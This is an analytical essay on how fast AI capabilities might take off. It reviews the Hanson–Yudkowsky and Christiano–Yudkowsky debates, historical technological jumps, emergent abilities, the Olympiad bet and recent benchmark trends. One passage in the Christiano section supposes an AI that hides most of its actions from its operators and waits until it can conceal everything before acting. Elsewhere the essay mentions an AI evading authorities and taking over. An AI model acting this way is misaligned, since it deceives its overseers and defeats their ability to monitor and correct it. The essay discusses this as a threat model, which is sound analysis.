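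If Hanson is right about this, a project that keeps its tools secret loses the improvements that outside users would have made, and it has to outpace a world economy in which everyone else is still trading tools.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that Engelbart's tools left his engineers' brains unchanged. He also said that a company like UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of the first animal or human brains. If it had an innovation much larger than farming, he asked, why should the effect not be at least as large? Engelbart's failure can't settle this, because his team never had such an innovation. It does show that a clear vision, a skilled team and a head start of many years are not enough.

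### Leaks, standards and trade

Hanson then listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the others. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if one win makes the next easier. It shrinks if competitors need one another's products, because the winner's suppliers also gain. It also shrinks if information leaks, especially if shared standards make that information easy to use.

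Hanson thought leads had become smaller over history. The form of life from which we descend seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

Yudkowsky agreed that all these factors mattered, but he expected AI systems to share very little, partly because their designs differed widely at the time. He argued that even two AIs with the same design would each form their own concept of an apple and build further knowledge on it, so their thoughts would be "written in a different language". He thought sharing might become harder as AIs grew more sophisticated, at least until they became very sophisticated.

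Hanson replied that nearly every new technology starts in a confusing variety of forms. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes, and later generations saw a single design as obvious. He therefore expected AI designs to converge, which would make sharing easier.

### Which history to extrapolate

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to use ideas that economists had tested on many cases of innovation and growth. Yudkowsky divided history by changes in the process that does the designing, such as the start of natural selection or the appearance of human minds. He argued that nobody could have foreseen the first self-copying molecule by extending earlier trends, because nothing like it had existed.

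Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's scheme against history. He reasoned that if changes to the designing process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three speed-ups were of similar size. The scheme also seemed to imply that writing caused the farming era, but few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little to help farming.

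Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had overinterpreted him, and that he had not thought of farming at all when he considered major innovations. Hanson then asked why a future change to the design process should cause a speed-up if past changes had not. He also pointed out that an AI might be able to rewrite itself but lack the wisdom to do it usefully.

Yudkowsky made the effective objection that it was absurd to predict a one-month doubling time for the economy both for a self-improving superintelligence and for a series of drugs that each add five IQ points. If the next big innovation were the drugs, he could believe that the economy would double every seven years. Hanson answered that his forecast was unconditional because it averaged over innovations he could not identify in advance. That defence is reasonable, but it limits what we can infer from the growth modes. Someone who knows that the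 next innovation is AI has information that the average leaves out, and none of the three earlier transitions involved machines doing research.

### The live debate of 2011

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. By then their dispute had turned to the relative importance of architecture (the basic design of a mind) and content (everything the mind has learned or inherited from its culture). *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the whole exchange written about fifteen years after it began, quotes some of the debate's main points.

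Hanson imagined a group of people with somewhat better brains than ours, alone in a forest. He said the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of everything our society has accumulated since people first had language. Yudkowsky pointed to other animals, which had a head start of millions of years and still lost to humans, who had the better architecture. Both examples are plausible, and neither settles how quickly a better mind could rebuild or absorb the content it lacks. If the people in the forest needed ten thousand years to catch up, a fast machine with access to a library might need much less time.

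Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human-level intelligence, of which perhaps only one or two were really important. Hanson expected many small insights and only a few large ones. After the debate he wrote that AI usually succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people use old methods more vigorously, and that new architectures deserve little of the credit. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had guessed in 2008 that a mind as clever as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer of that year, or perhaps even one from 1996.

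### How the predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores these side predictions by which man's view would have left a believer more surprised by later events. The reviewer gives Hanson a small advantage overall, but accepts that other weightings could produce a draw or a clear win for him. One commenter credits Yudkowsky with expecting very general AI systems to arrive soon, and Hanson with seeing the importance of computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. This evidence is indirect, because the two men disagreed mainly about an AI that does its own research, and no such system had been available to test.

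Hanson was wrong about brain emulation, which he had thought slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to come first. Machine learning has advanced enormously, while emulation looks about as distant as it did in 2008. The reviewer counts this as a small point for Yudkowsky, since both men were very unsure about dates. The error barely weakens the claim that cheap machine labour would speed up growth, because other kinds of machine could supply the labour. It does weaken Hanson's reason for expecting a sudden change, which was that emulations would match humans at most tasks. An AI that is brilliant at some jobs and poor at others would take over human work more unevenly.

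Hanson did worse on Cyc, a project whose staff have spent decades entering common-sense facts into a database by hand. He admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, but modern language models work without it. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing about the real world, and suggested replacing the English words in such a system with meaningless symbols to see what it could still do. After the 2011 debate, Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind.

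One commenter still defends Cyc as the right approach and sides with Hanson on this point. Another says Hanson's admiration for Cyc suggests that he thought each skill would need its own engineering, in which case deep learning should not have worked at all. Yudkowsky has made a similar claim about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, saying that he had expected general designs to work across many fields and Hanson had not. The reviewer searched the debate for that prediction but could not find it clearly stated. Yudkowsky had said that an AI with human-level skill at something like biological research would also be able to learn many other jobs, but not that its design would be simple.

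Hanson did much better on computing power. The deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Its methods were not new, but running them on graphics chips let its creators train a much larger network. In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the reviewer estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved about 44-fold between 2012 and 2020, while the computing power in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. Another commenter objects that the 44-fold figure comes from one narrow measure.

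Yudkowsky's defenders reply that computing power is little use without the right methods. One argues that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's papers than with today's chips. Another notes that a laptop can run a fairly good language model once somebody has trained it. The reviewer answers that such models are much weaker than the leading ones, and that a computer that can run a trained model but not train one falls well short of Yudkowsky's guess. Training costs on this scale also make it difficult for a small, secret project to match the leading ones, a possibility that his account of a sudden local takeoff allowed.

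The evidence on sharing is the most relevant to whether takeoff would be local. The reviewer thinks it strongly supports Hanson, because AI designs have converged. Most leading systems now use the transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, so one improvement can help with language, images and speech. Engineers can also connect a trained vision model to a trained language model at modest cost.

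Critics answer that developers still train most new language models from scratch, and that averaging two models' weights works only if the models began their training together. One critic also suggests that Yudkowsky's prediction was about what a particular AI has learned, not the general design that researchers publish, and on that reading it has held up better. But a rival can catch up without copying another system's concepts directly. It can adopt the same published methods or train on another system's output, as hobbyists did when they improved small models using text from GPT-4. Hanson therefore has the stronger case on whether progress spreads between projects, at least while developers publish their methods or sell access to their models.

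The number of insights is harder to score. Sam Altman described GPT-4 as the result of hundreds of small improvements on GPT-3, which sounds like Hanson's view. One commenter instead attributes most of the difference to more computing power and expects that, in hindsight, at most two real ideas will separate the models.

In 2017 the argument about content started again when Google DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero. The program learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level in a few days without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence for his side, because the program had done better without centuries of human knowledge. Hanson called it very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. Unlike most real work, Go also has fixed rules and lets a program create its own practice games. DeepMind's later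 system for the more complicated game StarCraft II began by learning from human players, and GPT-4 learned from a vast amount of human writing.

Hanson can explain a Go program much more easily than he could explain a system that became highly capable across many kinds of real work while learning very little from people. Such a system would weaken his case against a local takeoff, and would weaken it further if its owners kept it to themselves and their rivals could not reproduce it.

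## Christiano's case for continuous but accelerating growth

Hanson defended gradual change by pointing to the history of the economy, and he doubted that AI working on AI would cause a runaway. Christiano also defends gradual change, but he accepts that AI will take over AI research and that growth will then be roughly hyperbolic. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he writes that he and believers in a fast takeoff disagree mainly about what happens before superintelligent AI exists. Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in September 2021, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains his comments and the conversation that followed.

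### A test based on world output

Christiano expressed his view as a prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means growth of 100%. He likewise expects a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

The word "complete" means that the four-year period has to end before the one-year doubling starts. Without that condition, the prediction would hold automatically, because any year in which output doubles also falls inside a four-year period in which it at least doubles. Growth can speed up during the four years. If output grew by 10%, 15%, 25% and 35% in successive years, it would rise 2.13-fold, and Christiano would be right even if it doubled the following year. If it grew by 3%, 10%, 20% and 30% before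 doubling in a year, it would have risen only 1.77-fold, and he would be wrong, even though growth had sped up every year.

So the test measures how much warning the economy gives, and a smooth but very quick acceleration can fail it. Explosive growth can also pass it. On a hyperbolic curve with p = 2, output doubles between eight and four years before the date it reaches infinity, and the first one-year doubling starts only two years before that date.

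### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano's central argument has two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to build. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, affecting growth and military power almost as much as the better one.

Competition makes it likely that someone will build and use the weaker version. Christiano argues that if a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that would merely transform the world, and make enormous profits in the meantime. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, a later part of their discussion, he traces this to two regularities: valuable technologies generally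 take a lot of work, and larger rewards generally attract more people to do the work. Either one would make a sudden leap unlikely.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI research. If AI keeps getting better at research, it should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. He asks why it would instead overtake them only once it could double its ability in ten seconds.

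Suppose that people contribute 100 units of progress a year, while AI contributes 1 unit and doubles its contribution every year. Total annual progress rises by 1% in the first year, 7% in the fourth and 39% in the seventh, when AI overtakes people. After that, the total comes closer and closer to doubling every year. Growth speeds up quite quickly around the time AI overtakes people, but it doesn't exceed the rate at which AI was already improving. Christiano expected a doubling at that rate to take about a year rather than weeks.

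Yudkowsky rejects the second premise because a system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the impact. He knows of no company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and no cryptocurrency that had most of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano answered that he has no strong view about shares of the technology and claims only that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the final one. He argues that if some system could go "foom" in a day, then years earlier there was one that could do it in a month, and that earlier system would have taken off instead.

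That answer does not rebut one of Yudkowsky's examples. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything, at which point it may act. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its ability to conceal improved smoothly.

### Evolution, secret sauce and thresholds

Yudkowsky's main precedent for a jump is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano agrees that if early AI resembled a chimpanzee, it would be of little use and a fast takeoff would probably follow. But natural selection favoured whatever helped individuals at each step, not technological ability, and he regards the success of human groups as almost a fluke side effect. The trait that evolution optimises can change smoothly while others change very fast, and Christiano sees the same pattern in features of human technology that nobody is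 trying to improve. AI developers work directly on usefulness, so he thinks their equivalent of a chimpanzee would be so useful that anyone who had it in 2018 would almost certainly have gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

He adds that the plausibility of this explanation limits how strongly the chimpanzee case can support jumps. If someone would have given the explanation a one in three chance before looking at the evidence, then the human leap had at least a one in three chance of happening even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. The leap can therefore raise the odds that intelligence improves in jumps by at most a factor of three.

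Yudkowsky concedes that progress should look somewhat different when people deliberately pursue general ability. But he replies that, whatever evolution selected for, the human brain shows that small design changes can have very wide effects, and AI researchers might come across such a change. He thinks Christiano's view requires a peculiar kind of AI to come first, general enough to double world output in four years but not general enough to build a better AI. Evolution does show that small changes can have wide effects, but it is much weaker evidence about whether researchers looking for such a change will find it late and all at once, or early and in a weak form.

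A jump could also come from a "secret sauce", a key insight without which AI remains limited. Christiano replied that important technologies had rarely depended on one, and that AI applications had so far depended relatively little on key insights. When he asked for clear historical examples, Yudkowsky named fission weapons, the Wright brothers, the transformer, AlphaGo (the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016) and AlphaFold 2. Christiano thought transformers had helped significantly, but that the gain was not huge compared with what developers were getting from larger models.

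There may be a threshold of universality, above which a system can learn anything given enough time. Christiano expects developers to cross it early. If universality is so useful, they will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it, and the first universal systems will be weak. Yudkowsky finds this very plausible, but he asks what happens when someone gives such a system a hundred times more computing power, and he sees no reason why the next stage should take years.

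Christiano similarly expects that as automation finishes and people drop out of a process entirely, they will be adding only a little to its output, so their departure will not suddenly remove a bottleneck. Yudkowsky replies that horses did not leave road transport this way, nor did people leave the top level of Go.

### How fast the loop would run

Christiano argues that AI will be mediocre at recursive self-improvement before it is great at it. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a nuclear pile, which behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. Growth does begin once the factor passes 1, but it isn't necessarily fast. At 1.001, a quantity needs 693 rounds to double. Doubling would take 13 years if each round of AI improvement took a week, or 29 days if each took an hour.

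Yudkowsky also compares the rise of human technology with evolution. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is an instant on evolution's timescale. He suggests that AI might likewise go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in a month, or even an hour.

Christiano gave his own numbers in the comments on the exchange. He expected human researchers alone to double the efficiency of AI about once a year. Once AI did most of the work, he expected progress to be perhaps twice as fast, with a doubling every six months, and then to follow a roughly hyperbolic path. The curve he uses is

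1/(T − t)^α

where t is the current date, T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity, and α sets how sharply it bends. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, this corresponds to p = 1 + 1/α. Christiano left α open, and it makes a large difference to what follows the first six-month doubling.

| α | p | Successive doubling times, in months | Months from the start of the first doubling to infinity |
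|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.8 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 6, 5, 4.2, 3.6 | 38 |

In conversation, Christiano described doublings that take 12, 6 and then 3 months, which is the first row with one earlier doubling added. So even this gradualist path is extremely fast by the end. He expects something like it because machines that build more machines can grow exponentially without new technology, so any technical progress the expansion brings will make growth faster than exponential.

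He would also expect a sudden takeoff if people were at first unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then that changed. Much stronger systems would start contributing to that research all at once. If takeoff is fast, he thinks the most likely reason is that investment in AI never exceeds about 1% of the economy, so AI companies are still a small part of the world when their systems take off.

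### Aircraft, bombs and markets

The first conversation took place on the chat platform Discord on 14 September 2021, according to *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of the exchange. A week later Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, joined them for a second conversation. Much of the argument was about which earlier technologies AI resembles.

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was the Wright brothers' aeroplane. The brothers had built prototypes before it, but those were not aeroplanes that flew 80% more slowly. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano answers that the first aeroplane had little effect on the world. People had to make it much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was becoming an industry in which many competitors made steady progress. He thinks few people were working on flight because an early success was worth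 little. He expects AI to develop like computers, cars, trains, solar panels and nearly everything else, and says Yudkowsky expects it to develop like nuclear weapons.

Christiano treated the atomic bomb as the outer limit of how large a technological jump could plausibly be. Even that project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He guessed that after a few more years and tens of billions more dollars, the bomb offered a significant but not absurd gain in destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky replied that someone determined to find smooth trends could make even the bomb fit one by choosing to measure destruction against the whole industry's spending.

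In the later discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said that if one in twenty past technologies had had a sudden large impact, he would start from about a 5% chance that AI would too, and move away from that figure only for a specific reason. For the bomb, that reason was new physics. He saw no equivalent for AI, since the brain might not be fundamentally different from a neural network.

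Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger thought the general record hardly mattered, because human intelligence has already taken over the world once. He said that someone who knows they are in a bookshop does not worry that most shops sell no books. The underlying disagreement was about whether AI with general intelligence would be a larger version of existing systems or something new.

Yudkowsky also doubted that investors would fund every profitable step. He had read about the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, several weeks before the sharp market falls around it. He asked why companies would invest in weaker AI early enough to make its effects smooth if heavily traded markets can react so late. Christiano pointed out that the market as a whole had fallen only 1.5% in a few days, after falling 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger swings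 close to Evergrande.

Yudkowsky summed up his objection with a term from the investor Peter Thiel, who calls important facts that few people know "secrets". Yudkowsky reads Christiano as assuming that the route to powerful AI contains no secrets, so nobody could spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before someone else had spent $100 million on it. He thinks many inventions started as odd prototypes at the edge of a large field, where there was little investment.

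Christiano replied that leaps like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory enters a field previously led by individual programmers. He expected trillions of dollars to go into AI before takeoff, which would leave few large, cheap improvements for a newcomer to find. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

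In this part of the conversation, Yudkowsky asked how the chip designer Nvidia could keep charging far more than its chips cost to make if competition works so well. Christiano predicted that rivals would erode the markup, but Nvidia's margins widened during the AI boom that followed. This shows that a leader can keep a large advantage even when others have a strong incentive to catch up, though it doesn't show that AI capability will jump.

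### Why output might not register the change

Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until the end, partly because of Hanson's point that the rest of the economy holds growth back when only one sector improves, and partly because of regulation. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he argues, and most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it. A driverless car that can handle 99% of situations is almost worthless on existing roads. People could build new cities around such cars, but he thinks construction rules prevent it. In his view, only an AI clever enough to get around the authorities would break the trend, and he expects that AI to be lethal.

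Christiano thought that growth could come from factories, robots, solar panels, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might block these, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He also didn't think that AI had to spread to every business first. Google already accounted for about 1% of the American economy, and he imagined it and its peers reaching 10–20%.

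Yudkowsky's objection weakens the output test more than the argument behind it, because AI capabilities could grow smoothly but faster than the economy adopts them. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes such a case. Once AI is close to doing AI research, it could make three years' worth of progress in under one, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. The article adds that few people still find an overnight takeoff plausible, because experiments and training runs take time. If progress followed this course, Christiano's prediction about output would be wrong, but capabilities would still have grown without the jump Yudkowsky expects.

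### The search for a bet

Christiano wanted predictions on record. He complained that Yudkowsky kept describing AlphaGo and similar advances as defeats for gradualists without saying beforehand what gradualists would get wrong.

They first compared predictions about Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model. Christiano thought it was almost useless then, and guessed that its revenue would soon reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. Sales of AI coding tools have since grown far faster than Christiano guessed, but Yudkowsky can't claim much credit, since he had allowed for this outcome without predicting it.

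They also considered betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year. Christiano thought this very likely before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that it would favour Christiano, provided AI was clearly the cause. But if the growth never came, Yudkowsky could collect on the bet only when the world ended. Christiano estimated the value of machine translation at about $100 million a year, growing closer to twofold than tenfold annually. Yudkowsky cared about whether translation would suddenly become good enough for new uses, a change that might not show up in anyone's profits.

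Yudkowsky attributed the difficulty to their similar near-term forecasts. He expects business as usual until an abrupt end, and Christiano expects smooth growth that continues to the end, so both would extrapolate the same trends over the next few years. Even a decade of large economic effects from AI without a dangerous system would surprise Yudkowsky only mildly. The two eventually agreed on one bet, about whether AI would soon reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

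## Have capabilities jumped? The historical record and the AI record

Yudkowsky cited the atomic bomb and Christiano cited solar panels, and each could always find another invention that supported his view. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) took a more systematic approach. By 2020 it had examined 38 technological trends and measured how far new records departed from earlier progress.

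### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, many came from questions on Facebook and Quora, a cash bounty, and image searches for graphs showing abrupt change. For each technology, the researchers looked for something measurable, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and kept the cases with usable data.

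AI Impacts measured each jump by calculating how long the old trend would have taken to produce the same gain, then subtracting the time that had passed. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made a hundred years' progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counts jumps of at least ten years, and calls those of at least a hundred "large". A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure surprising.

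*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends. Twenty contained a jump equal to ten or more years of progress, 15 contained a large jump, and 12 contained a jump that was both large and robust. Only ten events produced the large, robust jumps. They include the first Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor.

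The size of a jump depends on the curve the researcher expects. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. If all ships followed that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. People who expect hyperbolic growth in AI may therefore see no jump where others see an enormous one. The hyperbolic growth in ships did not continue, and by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

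### The atomic bomb and the Atlantic flight

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other ways of drawing the trend.

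Explosive power per dollar shows no such leap. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to build per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including the cost of the Manhattan Project. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price covers only the explosive material, but they suggest that the bomb was an even smaller economic advance than Christiano had guessed. However, cost per ton doesn't measure the military advantage of being able to destroy a city with a single aircraft.

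The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how a jump can come from smooth progress. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Then Alcock and Brown crossed in a modified bomber at 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner and, by AI Impacts' measure, 351 years ahead of the trend.

Aeroplanes had been improving for years before one could cross the Atlantic. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the record average for a liner in 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of ships if it had been able to cross the ocean. But early aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. By the time their range was long enough, they were much faster than ships, so the first crossings added more than a decade of gains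 in aeroplane speed to the Atlantic record at once. Grace thinks someone who compared the progress of rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted the similar jump that missiles produced in 1957.

The study included two measures of AI, and neither jumped by ten years' worth of progress. Chess programs improved very smoothly between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, was only a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on just two years of competition results.

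### How often technologies jump

The researchers went looking for jumps, so they call the 32% of trends with a large, robust one a "loose upper bound" for similar technologies. The figure shows that such jumps occur, but we can't use it to estimate the odds for a technology chosen at random.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, estimated those odds in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had probably not been thinking about jumps, read about each, and judged that 12 had made a big one. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, giving 4 in 50, or roughly 10% after rounding up. A commenter from AI Impacts replied that the project had studied seven of the technologies Sempere considered likely big jumps and confirmed three. Applying that ratio to all 12 would give about 5 in 50.

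A sudden takeoff requires a jump near human level, not just at some point in AI's history. Sempere estimated that a technology that jumps at all has about a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. Combined with his estimate of how likely a technology is to ever jump, this implies about a 1% chance of a large, robust jump in a particular decade. For AI, he raised his estimates, mostly by intuition, to a 30% chance of ever jumping and, if it does, a 2% chance each year, which gives about 5% for a decade. He also noted that such rates might hold only while people do the research. Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens after people stop doing it.

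The number of jumps also varied with the type of measure. Sixteen of AI Impacts' trends tracked product features, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Measures close to the main purpose of an activity jumped less often than features did, which fits Christiano's view that progress is smoothest in whatever people are trying to improve. Grace left open whether greater effort makes a trend smoother.

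Jumps also tended to accompany changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The ceramic superconductor of 1987 worked at more than 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

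### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 the argument about jumps moved to language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On tasks such as multi-step reasoning, models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities. If so, developers' tests of existing models might give no warning of a dangerous ability in a larger one.

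Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a "mirage" created by how abilities were scored. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics" make abilities appear to emerge, while continuous metrics show smooth, predictable improvement.

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability pⁿ.

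| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 75% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 44% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Accuracy on each step rises by about five points from row to row. On a test of a hundred 20-step tasks, a model with 75% accuracy would probably score zero, and one with 80% might complete a single task. At 95% it would complete about 36, and at 99% about 82. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that researchers usually see only a few widely spaced points on such a curve, which makes the rise look even more abrupt.

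A pass mark has a more extreme effect. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a hidden score rises with the logarithm of a model's size, but the test records only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The result goes from 0 to 1 in one step, though nothing unusual happens to the model.

Someone who had measured accuracy on single steps could have predicted these jumps, but they are still real for anyone who needs the whole task done. A company cannot use an AI bookkeeper that makes one ruinous mistake in every set of accounts, and an AI that fails at one stage of a cyberattack does not break in. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail test but improves smoothly on a finer one. For safety, it is more useful to ask which of the two measures the harm depends on.

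In later experiments, scoring could not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, one in Chinese. Besides counting correct answers, it used two continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the right answer. All three measures began to improve markedly only after the training loss (how badly a model predicts text) fell below a threshold. Forecasters who looked only at weaker models would not have predicted this sudden change in the rate of improvement.

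*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random choices made during training. On addition problems longer than those in the training data, the models' scores fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. Whether a single training run shows a jump could therefore depend partly on luck.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions inside models during a single training run, though they often can't tell which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism. There is good evidence that some narrow skills arrive abruptly, but we can infer little from it about whether general ability could do the same, because thousands of skills that arrive at different times can add up to a smooth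 curve.

### The Olympiad bet

The only bet Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six hard problems for school students. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the competition would reach the gold-medal standard in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

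Google and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and according to a comment under the original post, Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result doubles the odds favouring his view over Christiano's. Someone who had thought Yudkowsky had a one in five chance of being the better guide would move to one in three. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only about 10%, because both men had thought failure likely.

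The bet mostly didn't test their views of takeoff, though even that doubling assumes it did. Christiano described his number as an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He had almost no trend to extrapolate, and investment in automated theorem proving had been low, so fast progress there would not contradict his claim that crowded fields advance smoothly. Still, he wrote in advance that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than steadily making models larger.

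AI had also reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year before the golds. Both results came sooner than Christiano had thought likely, but a slightly worse system still came first, as his argument for continuous progress predicts.

### Steady averages and abrupt benchmarks

Since 2024, broad measures of AI capabilities have risen steadily, while scores on some individual tests have gone from almost zero to high within months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve.

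| Date | Best ECI score | METR time horizon | Best ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | – |
| December 2024 | 142.3 (o1) | – | – |
| August 2025 | 150 (GPT-5) | 3.6 hours (GPT-5) | – |
| February 2026 | – | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | – |
| March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| July 2026 | – | – | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
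| September 2026 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | – | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The ECI has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. But no single model scored far above the others.

METR's series is also fairly regular on a logarithmic scale. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months since 2019. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%, so the GPT-5 figure in the table may be slightly high.

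The two series are consistent. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year is about three doublings a year, or one every four months.

On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months. Scores depend partly on the software around the model. The 62.7% comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's standard setup, which allows a like-for-like comparison. On the same day in September, the same model scored 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. Comparing that figure with March's 0.5% would count some of the effect of the software change as progress in the model.

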